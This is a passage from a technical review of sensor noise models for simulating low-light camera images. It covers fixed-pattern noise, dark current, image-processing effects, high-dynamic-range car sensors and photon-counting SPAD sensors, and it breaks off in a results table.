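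Researchers disagree about whether fixed-pattern noise matters. Wei and colleagues left it out of their 2020 model, citing improvements in sensor manufacturing. Zeng included it and calibrated it pixel by pixel. Adding it to Poisson-Gaussian training noise raised a denoiser's PSNR from 37.23 to 38.46 decibels on real images with an exposure ratio of 200, where the clean reference was exposed 200 times as long as the noisy image. At a ratio of 100, the gain was only 0.24 decibels. Mohammadi and colleagues subtracted a measured fixed pattern from images with an exposure ratio of 300 and gained 1.4 decibels with one denoiser and 2.0 with another.

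The camera model cannot explain the disagreement, because all three groups worked with the Sony A7S2. Several other differences probably do.

"Fixed-pattern noise" can mean variation between pixels in their response to light or in their offset. Response variation is proportional to the signal and nearly vanishes in the dark, but offset variation is present even with the lens cap on. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 3% refers to response variation, so it isn't evidence that offset variation is negligible.

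The effect of a sensor's fixed offsets also depends on how much the image is brightened afterwards. Mohammadi and colleagues mapped the offsets of two sensors at ISO 6400 and found them within about 0.05% of full range in the Sony and about 0.14% in the other. But experiments with the Sony images multiply pixel values by 100 or more, which turns an offset of 0.05% into at least 5%. The other sensor's images, at a ratio of 128, needed only a factor of 2 because the camera's own gain had already done most of the brightening, so 0.14% became 0.28%, far below the Sony's 5%. On the Sony sensor, the error was largely a uniform offset near the centre, while the fixed pattern dominated towards the borders.

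In a single dark frame, a fixed pattern is indistinguishable from random read noise, because both appear as variation between pixels. A pattern of 0.5 electrons on top of 2 electrons of read noise raises the standard deviation only to 2.06 electrons. Fitting one distribution to a single frame, as Wei and colleagues did after removing the row noise, therefore treats the pattern as random noise. The simulation then has the right amount of noise, but redraws the pattern for every image instead of repeating it.

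Averaging many dark frames separates the sensor's fixed pattern from random noise. *Learnability Enhancement for Low-light Raw Denoising* (2022) describes averaging 400 dark frames at different gain settings, which reduces a random error of 2 electrons to 0.1 and leaves the fixed pattern. The paper models each pixel's fixed error as a linear function of ISO, plus a black-level error measured at each ISO setting.

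Zhang and colleagues built training noise from recorded dark frames of the Sony. Drawing pixels at random, which destroys every spatial pattern, gave 42.57 decibels at a ratio of 200. Copying whole patches gave 42.70, and copying patches so that the colour filters also lined up gave 44.36. Keeping neighbouring pixels together therefore added only 0.13 decibels, while matching the colours added another 1.66. The patches also contained row noise, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the fixed pattern.

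Ignoring fixed-pattern noise is reasonable when the image needs little brightening or the camera subtracts a recent dark reference. In extreme darkness, neither the camera's manufacture date nor a single dark frame is enough to rule it out.

### Averaging over time

A network that processes video can combine frames to suppress noise, but this works only on errors that change from frame to frame. Taking the errors from the patch example and adding a fixed pattern of 0.5 electrons per pixel, with no relation between neighbours, the average of 100 frames contains these errors:

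| Source of error | At one pixel | In a 32 × 32 patch |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise and read noise | 0.28 | 0.009 |
| Row noise | 0.05 | 0.009 |
| Fixed-pattern noise | 0.50 | 0.016 |
| Black-level error | 0.30 | 0.30 |

At one pixel, fixed-pattern noise is now the largest error, though it was minor in a single frame. In the patch, averaging 100 frames reduces the combined error by about 8%, from 0.33 electrons to 0.30. A simulation with only independent noise would predict a 90% reduction, so it would greatly exaggerate the benefit of using video.

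These figures assume that the camera and the scene are still. A person moving across the image falls on different pixels in each frame, so software has to align the frames before averaging them. Part of the fixed pattern then averages out, but the black-level error does not.

In the noisiest pixels, errors from trap noise should be nearly independent from one video frame to the next. Chao and colleagues estimated that most traps in the 1,000 noisiest pixels switch on time scales between 1 and 500 microseconds, far shorter than the 33 milliseconds between frames. Averaging 100 frames would reduce an error of 10 electrons at such a pixel to 1, still well above a quiet pixel's error. Their method was inaccurate for times above 100 microseconds, so they can't rule out slower traps.

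A persistent error can at least be measured. Mohammadi and colleagues averaged their estimates of the black-level error over images with the same ISO and exposure time, and the PSNR rose from 46.34 to 46.82 decibels on indoor images at a ratio of 128. A car camera could do something similar while the car is being driven, if the offset changes slowly.

### Rounding and crosstalk

Converting a voltage to a whole number adds a rounding error of up to half a step in either direction. The usual model treats all errors in that range as equally likely, which gives a standard deviation of 0.29 steps. This error matters more at low gain, where each step represents more electrons. In Chao and colleagues' sensor, one step was 1.24 electrons at the lowest gain and 0.153 at the highest, giving standard deviations of 0.36 and 0.04 electrons.

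Rounding errors are close to independent as long as other noise spreads the readings over several steps. At the highest gain, the median read noise was about ten steps wide, which is more than enough. If the noise is much smaller than one step, neighbouring pixels that receive the same light round to the same number, so their errors are identical and averaging does not reduce them. A faint difference in brightness can also disappear if both levels round to the same number. These problems are unlikely in a conventional camera at high gain, but they can happen at low gain or when software later reduces the image to fewer bits.

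Crosstalk, the leakage of light or charge from one pixel into another, mostly blurs the image rather than correlating the noise. If a photon enters above one pixel and frees an electron in the next, that electron still counts only once. Randomly dividing a Poisson stream between two pixels gives two independent Poisson counts, so the shot noise remains independent. Electrical coupling between readout circuits does correlate noise, because it adds part of one pixel's error to its neighbour's. *Automotive 2.1 μm Full-Depth Deep Trench Isolation CMOS Image Sensor* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Samsung car sensor with trenches cut through the full depth of the silicon between pixels, which suppress both optical and electrical crosstalk.

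### Dark current and temperature

Heat frees electrons in silicon, and once a pixel collects them, they are indistinguishable from the electrons that light releases. This dark current grows in proportion to the exposure time and roughly exponentially with temperature. It adds an offset to the signal, and because the electrons arrive at random, it also adds its own shot noise. The current varies between pixels, so it also creates a fixed pattern, which changes as the sensor warms up.

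Abarca and Theuwissen (2023), in *A CMOS Image Sensor Dark Current Compensation Using In-Pixel Temperature Sensors*, measured a dark current of 15 electrons per second at 0 °C and 248 at 50 °C, and report that dark current typically doubles every 5 to 10 °C. Over a video frame of 1/30 second, dark current adds 0.5 electrons at 0 °C and 8.3 at 50 °C, and the latter is about twice the signal in a pixel that collects 4 electrons from light. Their test pixels were 11 micrometres wide and had more than ten times the area of a 3-micrometre pixel in a car camera, so these figures overstate the problem for cars.

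*A 316MP, 120FPS, High Dynamic Range CMOS Image Sensor* describes a closer comparison, a cinema-scale sensor with pixels 4.3 micrometres wide. At a chip temperature of 70 °C, its dark current averaged 55 electrons per second, or 1.8 per video frame. The shot noise from those electrons raises the sensor's read noise from 1.8 to about 2.3 electrons. If the dark current doubled every 5 to 10 °C above 70 °C, it would reach between 15 and 117 electrons per frame at 100 °C. This is a rough extrapolation, and car sensors use special manufacturing steps to reduce dark current.

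Car sensors have to work at high temperatures. *Automotive 3.0 µm Pixel High Dynamic Range Sensor with LED Flicker Mitigation* (Oh, Velichko and colleagues, 2020) gives an operating range of −40 to +125 °C. The sensor combines a sensitive readout for dark areas with a less sensitive one for bright areas. At the brightness where it switches between them, the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 32 decibels at 25 °C to 25 decibels at 100 °C, or from about 40 to 18 as a plain ratio. Above 80 °C, a fixed pattern limited the ratio at this brightness, because differences in leakage between pixels were much larger than the shot noise of the dark current. Yoo and colleagues likewise found that leakage and its unevenness rose exponentially with temperature.

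Both sets of measurements concern the switch to the less sensitive readout, where a pixel already holds thousands of electrons, so they provide little information about a pixel that holds 4. Oh and colleagues published their dark currents only relative to one factory's process, so readers can't convert them to electrons per pixel. Anyone simulating a car camera in the dark would need dark frames from that camera at its actual working temperatures.

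*Learnability Enhancement for Low-light Raw Denoising* states that mainstream modern sensors no longer suffer from temperature dependence within their normal operating range. That may be true of a photographer's camera taking short exposures at room temperature, but it isn't true of the car sensors at 80 °C and above. Night air keeps many cameras cooler than that, but a chip also heats itself, and its temperature can change during a drive.

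Subtracting a dark reference helps only if the reference matches the sensor's temperature. Abarca and Theuwissen used the pixels themselves as thermometers and calculated a reference from the readings. At 50 °C and an exposure of one second, subtracting it reduced the median dark signal from 300 electrons to 50, and the variation between pixels from 40 electrons to 15. No reference can remove the shot noise of the dark current, because those electrons arrive at random in every frame. A dark signal of 300 electrons has shot noise of about 17 electrons, more than four times the signal of a pixel that collects 4 electrons from light.

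## What does image processing do to the noise before a network sees it?

Most networks receive images that an image signal processor has already altered. The processor changes the strength of the noise and makes errors at neighbouring pixels depend on one another, even if they were independent in the sensor.

### Averaging and sharpening

Many processing steps replace each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours. Azzari and colleagues show that if the original errors are independent, such a step multiplies their variance by the sum of the squared weights.

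In the simplest case, a program averages each pixel with the one to its right. Both weights are ½, so the noise variance falls to ¼ + ¼, or half, of its original value. But neighbouring results now share one original pixel, so their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

Averaging over squares of 3 × 3 pixels goes further, cutting an error of 2.83 electrons (from 4 electrons of signal and 2 electrons of read noise) to a third. Results that lie side by side share six of their nine original pixels. Sharpening has the opposite effect. The version in the table doubles each pixel's value and subtracts a quarter of the value of each of its four nearest neighbours.

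| Processing | Error at one pixel | Correlation between neighbours | Error in a 32 × 32 patch | Patch error if the noise were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.83 | 0 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| 3 × 3 average | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.086 | 0.029 |
| Sharpening | 5.83 | −0.24 | 0.092 | 0.182 |

Smoothing makes the image look far cleaner, but the average over a patch the size of a distant person is hardly more accurate than it was before smoothing. The last column gives the patch error in a simulation that matches the noise at single pixels but draws each pixel's noise independently. For a smoothed image, the simulation understates the patch error by a factor of three, which makes large, faint objects too easy to detect in simulated images. For a sharpened image, it overstates the patch error by a factor of two.

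### From black level to colour

Subtracting the black level shifts every value by the same amount and doesn't change the noise, unless the software also clips negative values. But a wrong black level spoils calibration. Koren (2026), in *Image Sensor Noise model for Image System Simulation*, shows that subtracting too little compresses the dark end of the photon transfer curve until the dark noise can't be calculated. Subtracting too much makes some dark patches negative, so they drop out of the fit.

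The simplest method of colour reconstruction, or demosaicing, gives a red pixel the average green value of its four green neighbours. If the neighbours have independent errors of 2.83 electrons each, the filled-in value has an error of 1.41 electrons, and its error has a correlation of 0.5 with each of theirs. The noise is now correlated between pixels, and it is also uneven, because the measured green values are twice as noisy as the filled-in ones.

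*A Generative Model for Digital Camera Noise Synthesis* (2023) found little noise correlation even between adjacent pixels in raw images, but clear correlation in finished pictures, and attributes the difference to this step. According to *NM-FlowGAN* (2023), the strength of the noise depends on the camera and ISO setting, but the pattern of correlation varies little with either.

Better algorithms use one colour to guide the reconstruction of another, since most edges appear in all three, but this also makes the errors in the three colours correlated. *How to Best Combine Demosaicing and Denoising?* (2024) measured correlations between colours of 0.4 to 0.89, depending on the algorithm, with the highest from a neural network. *A Review of an Old Dilemma* (2020) reports that noise in brightness grows as a result, while noise in colour shrinks but turns into broad blotches, which take stronger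 filtering to remove. If the errors in all three colours were identical, the brightness noise would be √3, or about 1.7, times as strong as with independent errors. In practice, a denoiser that ran after colour reconstruction worked best when set for about 1.5 times the original noise.

### Noise reduction and the tone curve

Noise reduction averages pixels heavily in flat areas and lightly near edges, to avoid blurring the edges. The remaining noise depends on what is in the picture, so a formula based on brightness alone cannot predict it. The software may also treat a person who barely differs from the background as part of a flat area and remove them along with the noise. *CFA Bayer image sequence denoising and demosaicking chain* (2018) warns that noise and real structure are hard to tell apart once an image has gone through the whole processing chain.

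The tone curve brightens dark areas and amplifies their noise. Suppose that white corresponds to 400 electrons and the curve has a gamma of 2.2. A pixel that records 200 electrons has a typical error of about 14 electrons, five times that of a pixel that records 4. In the finished picture, the brighter pixel has a value of 186 out of 255, and a typical error moves it by about 6 levels. The darker pixel has a value of 31, which a typical upward error raises by 9 levels and a typical downward error lowers by 13. The darker pixel is now noisier than the brighter one, and its errors no longer average zero.

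Noise in processed images can deviate from the Poisson-Gaussian formula even without a tone curve. For *Empirical Characterization of Camera Noise*, Baumgartner, Hinsche and Manduchi (2013) took 2,100 pictures of a motionless scene with an industrial camera. They used its 8-bit colour output with gamma correction and white balance switched off. Above a certain brightness, variance rose roughly in a straight line with the mean. In the darkest areas it fell well below that line, partly because the output can't be negative. The slope also changed with exposure time, which the formula does not predict. The researchers could not explain this change.

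### Resizing and compression

When a program shrinks an image to half its width and height, the effect on the noise depends on the method. If the program averages each block of 2 × 2 pixels, each pixel's error falls from 2.83 to 1.41 electrons, and the errors stay independent because the blocks don't overlap. If it keeps one pixel in four and discards the rest, the error stays at 2.83. A 32 × 32 patch becomes 16 × 16 either way, but the error in the patch's mean is 0.088 electrons with averaging and 0.177 with discarding. Methods that blend overlapping groups of pixels also add correlation between the errors of neighboring pixels.

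JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. Small strengths round to zero, which removes much of the fine-grained noise. The remaining noise consists of whole wave patterns, so it extends across the block.

*Noise-Level Estimation from Single Color Image* (2019) compared file types at an extreme gain setting, ISO 409,600. The correlation between noise in different colours was about 0.002 in raw images, 0.09 in PNG files, which compress without loss, and 0.5 in JPEG files. Camera processing other than compression may account for part of the difference.

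### Adding noise to a finished picture

*Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC* (Bhatt and Kaiser, 2025) reports that denoisers are commonly trained on ordinary photographs with Gaussian noise of the same strength added to every pixel. No real camera produces such pictures. The added noise is equally strong in dark and bright areas, and it varies independently between colours and from pixel to pixel. A camera's own noise reduction and compression would have removed most of this kind of grain.

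A network trained on these pictures can learn to suppress noise by averaging a few neighbouring pixels. This works when the noise in each pixel is independent, but it barely reduces a blotch ten pixels wide, which the network may then misidentify as an object.

Adjusting the strength of the noise to each pixel's brightness fixes only part of the problem, because it leaves out the correlations that processing creates. A developer can reproduce these by adding noise to the raw image and then processing it as the real camera would. This also reproduces side effects that are hard to model directly, such as the extra noise from clipping and sharpening that *Modeling sRGB Camera Noise with Normalizing Flows* (2022) describes. In *Rawgment* (2022), Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues at Sony vary the brightness and blur of raw training images, correct the amount of noise to match, and then apply the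 non-linear processing. They report that this doubled recognition accuracy in difficult conditions.

Koren tested the same order of steps with a camera simulator. He dimmed an ideal image of a test chart to 1/32 of its brightness, added noise calibrated on a 24-megapixel camera and multiplied the result by 32. He then compared it with a real photograph at the corresponding gain. The two images differed by about 12% in information capacity, the number of bits one pixel can convey about an edge with 4:1 contrast. Neither image had sharpening or noise reduction, which are the hardest steps to imitate.

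### The SNIC study: a phone that smoothed its raw files

Adding noise to a raw image assumes that the camera's raw images are unprocessed. Bhatt and Kaiser found that this was not true of a common phone, the iPhone 11 Pro. They tested its main and telephoto cameras, along with the compact Sony RX100 IV and the professional Sony A7R III.

Raw files in the DNG format usually include a noise profile, which gives the a and b of the Poisson-Gaussian formula. Researchers often simulate noise from these numbers. The iPhone's profile has one pair for all colours, and its value of a levels off at high ISO settings. That makes no physical sense, since a is the gain, which rises with the ISO setting. Profiles from the newer iPhone 15 Pro level off too.

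The researchers then did their own photon transfer calibration by photographing a blank poster board in even daylight. The Sony cameras gave plausible results, but the iPhone's gain levelled off again. At ISO 1600 and 1/320 of a second, flat areas in a photograph of a textured scene were grainy, while similar areas in the poster photograph were smooth. Bhatt and Kaiser had written an app that switched off all optional processing, so they concluded that the phone smooths uniform images even in its raw files. The blank target that calibration requires had triggered the smoothing, so the calibration understated the noise.

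To correct this, they took 156 raw photographs of six textured scenes at a range of ISO settings. They modelled the gain for each colour as a = k · ISO^m, so that it keeps rising, and fitted the constants k and m to the noise at two middle settings. The RX100 IV needed the correction only at its highest settings, and the A7R III didn't need it at all. For the iPhone, they also replaced the Gaussian read noise with recorded dark frames, ten for each ISO setting. Dark frames made no measurable difference for the Sony cameras.

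They tested the result with NAFNet, a denoiser that other researchers had trained on real phone photographs. It processed 79,164 small squares cut from the photographs, in versions with real noise, noise from the DNG profile and noise from the new model. A perfect simulation would give the denoiser the same PSNR as real noise.

| Camera | PSNR on real noise | Gap with DNG profile | Gap with SNIC model | Reduction |
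|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 11 Pro, main | 25.91 | 5.33 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| iPhone 11 Pro, telephoto | 27.48 | 3.73 | 1.73 | 53.6% |
| Sony RX100 IV | 32.57 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 19.4% |
| Sony A7R III | 36.59 | 1.36 | 1.31 | 3.7% |

The paper's headline reduction of 54–64% therefore applies only to the two iPhone cameras. Adobe's profiles for the Sony cameras were already about as good as the new model. The denoiser scored higher on simulated noise than on real noise in every row, so even the corrected simulation made the task look easier than it was.

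The test somewhat favours the new model, because the squares came from the same photographs the researchers used to tune it. However, noise may not account for the whole remaining gap. A real noisy photograph and its clean reference are separate exposures, and a tiny camera movement between them lowers the PSNR, whereas simulated pairs line up perfectly. This might be why the A7R III still has a 1.3-decibel gap with two models that agree closely.

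Bhatt and Kaiser also published 6,602 images of 30 other scenes, in raw and finished form. They made the finished images with the open-source program LibRaw, so those images don't show how the phone's own processing would affect the noise.

### Car sensors that merge several readings

A street at night may contain both a headlight and a person in a dark coat, and a single reading can't record both well. Car cameras therefore mostly run in high-dynamic-range mode, but older noise tests assume a standard range (Skorka, Romanczyk and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Signal and Noise Metrics of High Dynamic Range Image Sensors*). Some high-dynamic-range sensors merge exposures of different lengths. Others have a large and a small light-sensitive area in each pixel, or read the same exposure at several gains.

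In *Automotive CMOS Image Sensor Family with 2.1µm LFM Pixel*, Innocent, Velichko and colleagues report measurements of an 8.3-megapixel onsemi sensor. The sensor reads its main exposure at three gains. The high-gain reading has the least noise but can hold only 1,500 electrons, compared with 10,000 at medium gain and 600,000 at low gain. A second, much shorter exposure, read only at low gain, covers anything brighter, such as the sun.

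Noise jumps wherever the sensor switches from one reading to the next. Up to 100 °C, the signal-to-noise ratio at each switch was around 30 decibels, a ratio of about 32. For a signal of 10,000 electrons, the total noise is therefore about 316 electrons. Shot noise contributes only 100, so the low-gain reading must have a read noise of about 300 electrons.

At the next join, an exposure a seventieth as long replaces the longer one and collects about 8,600 electrons instead of 600,000. In the formula from *Multi-exposure HDR Imaging* (2026), the signal-to-noise ratio of an unsaturated pixel always rises with exposure time, so switching to a shorter exposure lowers it. The software must also multiply the short exposure's pixel values by 70 to match the long one, which multiplies their noise by 70.

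| Electrons in the long exposure | Reading in use | Noise | Variance | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below 10,000 | Medium gain | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Just above 10,000 | Low gain | 316 | 100,000 | 32 |
| Just below 600,000 | Low gain | 830 | 690,000 | 720 |
| Just above 600,000 | Short exposure × 70 | 22,000 | 480 million | 27 |

These estimates leave out the medium-gain reading's own read noise and the uneven response of the pixels, which lowers the ratio in very bright areas. The estimate for the last row is 28.7 decibels, and Innocent and colleagues report slightly below 30.

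A straight line of variance against mean cannot pass through all these values. A line fitted below 10,000 electrons predicts a noise of 110 electrons at a signal of 12,000, but the estimate for the low-gain reading is 319. The jump also depends on temperature. At 125 °C, the signal-to-noise ratio where the low-gain reading takes over fell to about 25 decibels, which corresponds to a noise of 560 electrons instead of 316.

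A person whose reflected light produces 4 electrons per pixel is far below the lowest join, so one line can still describe the noise there. The joins matter more for people in headlights, whose clothes may be brighter than the join in some places and darker in others. They also interfere with making dark images from bright ones. If a developer halves the light at a pixel with 12,000 electrons, the new signal of 6,000 should have about 80 electrons of noise. But half of the original 300 electrons of read noise remains, which thinning can't remove, so the total is about 170.

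A good simulation generates each reading separately, with its own gain and read noise, and then merges the readings by the sensor's rules. It also has to imitate the sensor's output format. *Automotive 3 µm HDR Image Sensor with LFM and Distance Functionality*, by Velichko, Guidash and colleagues, describes a related onsemi design that combines three exposures into a 20-bit number and four into a 24-bit one. The 8.3-megapixel sensor compresses 26 bits into 16, so a developer must undo the compression before converting pixel values to electrons.

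*ISETHDR* (2024) simulates driving scenes as seen by a sensor with a large and a small light-sensitive area in each pixel. In one scene, stray light in the lens saturates the large areas across much of the image, but the small ones keep a motorcyclist visible. Such simulation is not yet routine. Koren still lists high-dynamic-range sensors as future work for his simulator. *A review of IEEE P2020 noise metrics* (Skorka and Romanczyk, 2022) describes a standard that adapts noise tests to car cameras with 16 to 32 bits per value.

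### Raw images or finished pictures?

If a network receives raw images, the simulation only has to cover the sensor: its gains, read noise, black level, shared errors and any merging of readings. For a network that receives finished pictures, it must also reproduce every later processing step, in the right order and with the right settings. Some of these settings, such as white balance and the strength of noise reduction, change from one image to the next. Errors in the sensor model can also grow during processing, because the tone curve magnifies small errors in dark areas several times.

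Raw images are therefore safer for simulation, but the advantage is smaller than it looks. The iPhone's raw files show that a manufacturer may process the data before anyone else can read it, and Bhatt and Kaiser warn that a software update could change the smoothing. Developers who make raw images by converting finished pictures still have to model the processing steps in reverse.

A carmaker that controls its own image processor can avoid most of the extra modelling by running simulated raw images through the actual hardware. If the camera module is sealed and outputs only finished pictures, developers can't insert simulated noise before processing, so they need photographs of real dark scenes from that module to learn what its noise looks like.

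## How do the models change for sensors that count single photons?

Photon-counting sensors almost eliminate read noise, the Gaussian part of the Poisson-Gaussian model. Drawing Poisson counts simulates the remaining shot noise in a dark image, but not the false counts these sensors also produce, some of which depend on earlier detections or on detections in a neighbouring pixel. Many of these sensors also report only whether a pixel detected anything, so their output doesn't follow a Poisson distribution even without false counts.

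### Avalanche diodes and quanta image sensors

A single-photon avalanche diode, or SPAD, is a light-sensitive diode held at such a high voltage that one freed electron can set off an avalanche of others. *Single-photon avalanche diode imagers in biophotonics* (Bruschini, Homulle and colleagues, 2019) describes how a circuit lowers the voltage to stop the avalanche before the current destroys the diode, then raises it again for the next photon. It also explains that each avalanche produces a large electrical pulse, so the small errors of a conventional readout hardly matter.

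A quanta image sensor works without avalanches. Its pixels hold charge on such a small capacitance that a single electron changes the voltage measurably. The pixels can therefore be much smaller, as a comparison by Gnanasambandam, Elgendy and colleagues (2019), in *Megapixel photon-counting color imaging using quanta image sensor*, shows:

| | Conventional sensor (Sony IMX253) | SPAD sensor (SwissSPAD2) | Quanta image sensor |
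|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel width in micrometres | 3.45 | 16.4 | 1.1 |
| Peak share of photons detected | 72% | 39.5% | 86% |
| Dark counts per pixel per second | 2.4 | 75 | 0.068 |
| Frames per second | 30 | 97,700 | 1,040 |

Dark counts are detections that occur without light. The SPAD pixel has about 220 times the area of the quanta sensor's pixel, which explains part of the difference in their dark counts. Over a video frame of 1/30 second, the SPAD pixel averages 2.5 dark counts, more than half the signal of a pixel that collects 4 electrons from light.

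### Read noise at a threshold

In its simplest mode, a quanta image sensor outputs 1 if a pixel's reading is above 0.5 electrons and 0 if it is below. According to *High Dynamic Range Imaging at the Quantum Limit*, a sensor can count photons with more than 90% certainty if its read noise is below 0.3 electrons. A read noise of 0.3 electrons is still too high for the darkest scenes, because that noise alone pushes 4.8% of empty pixels over the threshold.

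*The Quanta Image Sensor* (Fossum, Ma and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of 100 pixels that average 0.01 electrons each, so the total should be 1. The expected total is 1.04 with read noise of 0.15 electrons, but 5.68 with 0.30 electrons. The same calculation gives 2.8 for the 0.24 electrons that Gnanasambandam and colleagues report for their sensor. The threshold turns read noise into a bias, as clipping at black does, because an empty pixel can wrongly give 1 but never −1.

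*Effect of the Transition Points Mismatch on Quanta Image Sensors* examines another problem, which is that the threshold can differ between pixels. With read noise of 0.24 electrons, a pixel with a threshold of 0.4 fires in 4.8% of empty exposures, compared with 1.9% for a pixel with the correct threshold. The difference repeats in every frame and is therefore a form of fixed-pattern noise. A simulation has to add read noise before it applies the threshold, and should give each pixel its own threshold.

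### The binary-pixel model

A SPAD camera divides an exposure into N short periods, or gates. In each gate, a pixel outputs 1 if it detected at least one event and 0 if it detected none. Suppose events arrive at random, with an average of λ per gate. By the Poisson distribution, the probability of no event is exp(−λ), so the pixel fires with probability

p = 1 − exp(−λ)

The camera adds up the results of all N gates. If the gates are independent, the total X follows a binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in N independent trials. Its mean is Np and its variance is Np(1 − p).

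Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 increases the light tenfold, but p rises only from 0.095 to 0.632, so the count rises 6.6 times. The uncounted events arrived in gates in which the pixel had already fired. Engineers call this loss pile-up. Software can correct the average by calculating λ = −ln(1 − X/N), but it can't recover the lost information.

With 255 gates, the model gives these values:

| Events per gate (λ) | Average count | Standard deviation of the count | Signal-to-noise ratio after correction | Ratio if every event counted |
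|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 161 | 7.7 | 12.2 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 242 | 3.5 | 11.0 | 27.7 |
| 5 | 253 | 1.3 | 6.6 | 35.7 |

The fourth column uses a formula from Fossum and colleagues, √N · λ/√(exp(λ) − 1), which peaks near λ = 1.6. In brighter light, nearly every gate fires, so the count varies less but becomes a poorer measure of brightness. The variance equals the mean times (1 − mean/N), so it rises and then falls as the mean increases. Fitting the photon transfer method's straight line to such a sensor will therefore give the wrong answer.

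In the dark, however, the binomial distribution is almost the same as the Poisson. A pixel that averages 4 events over 255 gates gives an average count of 3.97. Pile-up matters for headlights and lit shop windows, and for anyone who makes dark images from bright ones. If a pixel averages one event per gate (λ = 1), thinning its recorded count to a tenth gives a firing probability of 0.063 instead of the correct 0.095, so the simulated pixel is a third too dark. A developer has to correct for pile-up first, then reduce λ and simulate new gates.

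Dutton, Gyongy and colleagues used a SPAD sensor to confirm a related theory for pixels that need several photons to fire (*Single Photon Counting Performance and Noise Analysis of CMOS SPAD-Based Image Sensors*, 2016). The mathematics of thresholds is therefore well supported, but the assumption that gates and pixels are independent is weaker.

### Dark counts, afterpulsing, crosstalk and dead time

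Dark counts are a SPAD's equivalent of dark current. *Modeling for Single-Photon Avalanche Diodes* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) explains that the diode's strong electric field frees electrons, as heat does. In the model, dark counts add to λ at a rate that differs between pixels.

Afterpulsing is a delayed false detection in a pixel that has just fired. Defects in the silicon trap some of the avalanche's charge and release it later, which can start another avalanche. Vinogradov (2026), in *First-Order Statistic of Afterpulsing and Crosstalk Events in Silicon Photomultipliers*, points out that an afterpulse differs from a true detection only in its statistics. He cites a comparison of three models of the delay on several commercial SPADs, in which none fitted every device.

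In crosstalk, an avalanche in one pixel emits a few photons, and a neighbouring pixel may detect one. Most crosstalk happens almost instantly, but some of the charge freed by these photons takes nanoseconds to drift into the neighbour's sensitive region.

Dead time is the period after an avalanche when the pixel can't detect anything, usually 10 to 100 nanoseconds. Designers can shorten it, but Bruschini and colleagues warn that this increases afterpulsing. They give a typical afterpulse probability of 0.1 to 10%.

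*Time-Resolved Diffuse Optical Spectroscopy and Imaging Using Solid-State Detectors* likewise assigns afterpulses to the pixel that fired and crosstalk to others. For the independence assumptions, the consequences are:

| Effect | Dependence between pixels | Dependence between moments |
|---|---|---|
| Dark counts | None | None, although each pixel's average rate persists |
| Afterpulsing | None | Yes, within one pixel |
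| Crosstalk | Yes, mainly between neighbours | Only when delayed |
| Dead time | None | Yes, after each detection |

Suppose a pixel averages 100 detections and each has a 10% chance of causing one afterpulse. The average rises to 110 and the variance to 130, because some detections now come in pairs. A Poisson simulation with the same average would have a variance of 110, so its standard deviation would be about 8% too small. Crosstalk has the same effect on the total over a patch of pixels, but the count at any single pixel still looks like a Poisson count, so checking pixels one at a time would not reveal it. Both effects are modest compared with the row noise and black-level errors of conventional sensors.

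### How Liu and colleagues calibrated a SPAD camera

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Noise Modeling for SPAD Intensity Imaging*, built a noise model for the SPAD Alpha, a camera with 1024 × 1024 pixels. In their model, a pixel fires in each gate with probability

p = 1 − exp(−ηS/N − Dt − B)

where S is the clean signal over all N gates, η the pixel's relative sensitivity, D its dark count rate and t the length of a gate. B is a constant for all other false detections, including afterpulsing and crosstalk.

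They measured D and B in the dark. At each of ten gate lengths, from 1 to 1,200 microseconds, they recorded 20,000 to 100,000 binary frames and counted how often each pixel fired. Dark counts increase with gate length but B does not, so fitting the formula to all ten settings separates the two. They also marked 3.1% of the pixels as bad, including some that fired in more than half of the dark gates.

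They then photographed an evenly lit surface, corrected for pile-up and subtracted the dark counts. They divided the typical response by each pixel's response to get a map of corrections for uneven sensitivity.

Liu and colleagues did not separate afterpulsing from crosstalk because the camera doesn't record when each detection happened. Exact detection times make it possible to separate them. *A new double multiplication region method* plots the intervals between pulses, which follow a known curve if all pulses are independent. The surplus of short intervals above that curve gave an afterpulsing probability of 5.4% for the paper's device.

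In *High-resolution single-photon imaging with physics-informed deep learning*, Bian, Song and colleagues (2023) tried to identify afterpulses and crosstalk without exact detection times. They classed a dark detection as an afterpulse if the same pixel had fired in the previous frame, and as crosstalk if a neighbour had fired in the same frame. Liu and colleagues object that independent dark counts can meet these rules by chance.

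The objection depends on the length of the gate. At 75 dark counts per second, a pixel fires by chance in about 1.5 of every million 20-nanosecond gates, the length Bian and colleagues used, so neighbouring pixels rarely fire together by chance. In a 1,200-microsecond gate, a pixel fires by chance 8.6% of the time, and in about half of those cases at least one of its eight neighbours would fire too. The rules would then class many independent dark counts as crosstalk.

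The combined constant B is measured in the dark, so it does not account for the additional afterpulses and crosstalk that occur when light triggers more avalanches. The simulation also draws each pixel separately, so dark frames contain roughly the right number of crosstalk detections, but the simulation does not place them next to the detections that caused them.

### The denoising test

The researchers trained denoisers on clean photographs from conventional cameras with simulated SPAD noise added. They then tested the denoisers on 100 pairs of real images from the SPAD Alpha, with exposures of 5 to 200 milliseconds. The noisy image in each pair was a single frame with the camera's corrections switched off. The clean reference was an average of about 100 frames, corrected by the camera's software and then with the researchers' own sensitivity map.

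They compared their model with four others. The simpler alternatives used the same binomial shot noise. One added Gaussian noise, and another added recorded dark frames, following Zhang and colleagues. A third, called 2-Shots, generated new noise from very few dark frames and subtracted a smoothed dark frame before denoising. The fourth was the model by Bian and colleagues.

Liu and colleagues also tested direct correction, which adjusts a real image for pile-up, subtracts the measured dark counts, evens out the sensitivity and fills in bad pixels from their neighbours. It can replace the denoiser or come before it. The table includes LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure visible difference. Lower LPIPS is better.

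| Method | PSNR, raw image | LPIPS, raw image | PSNR, finished picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No processing | 9.9 | 0.774 | 8.4 |
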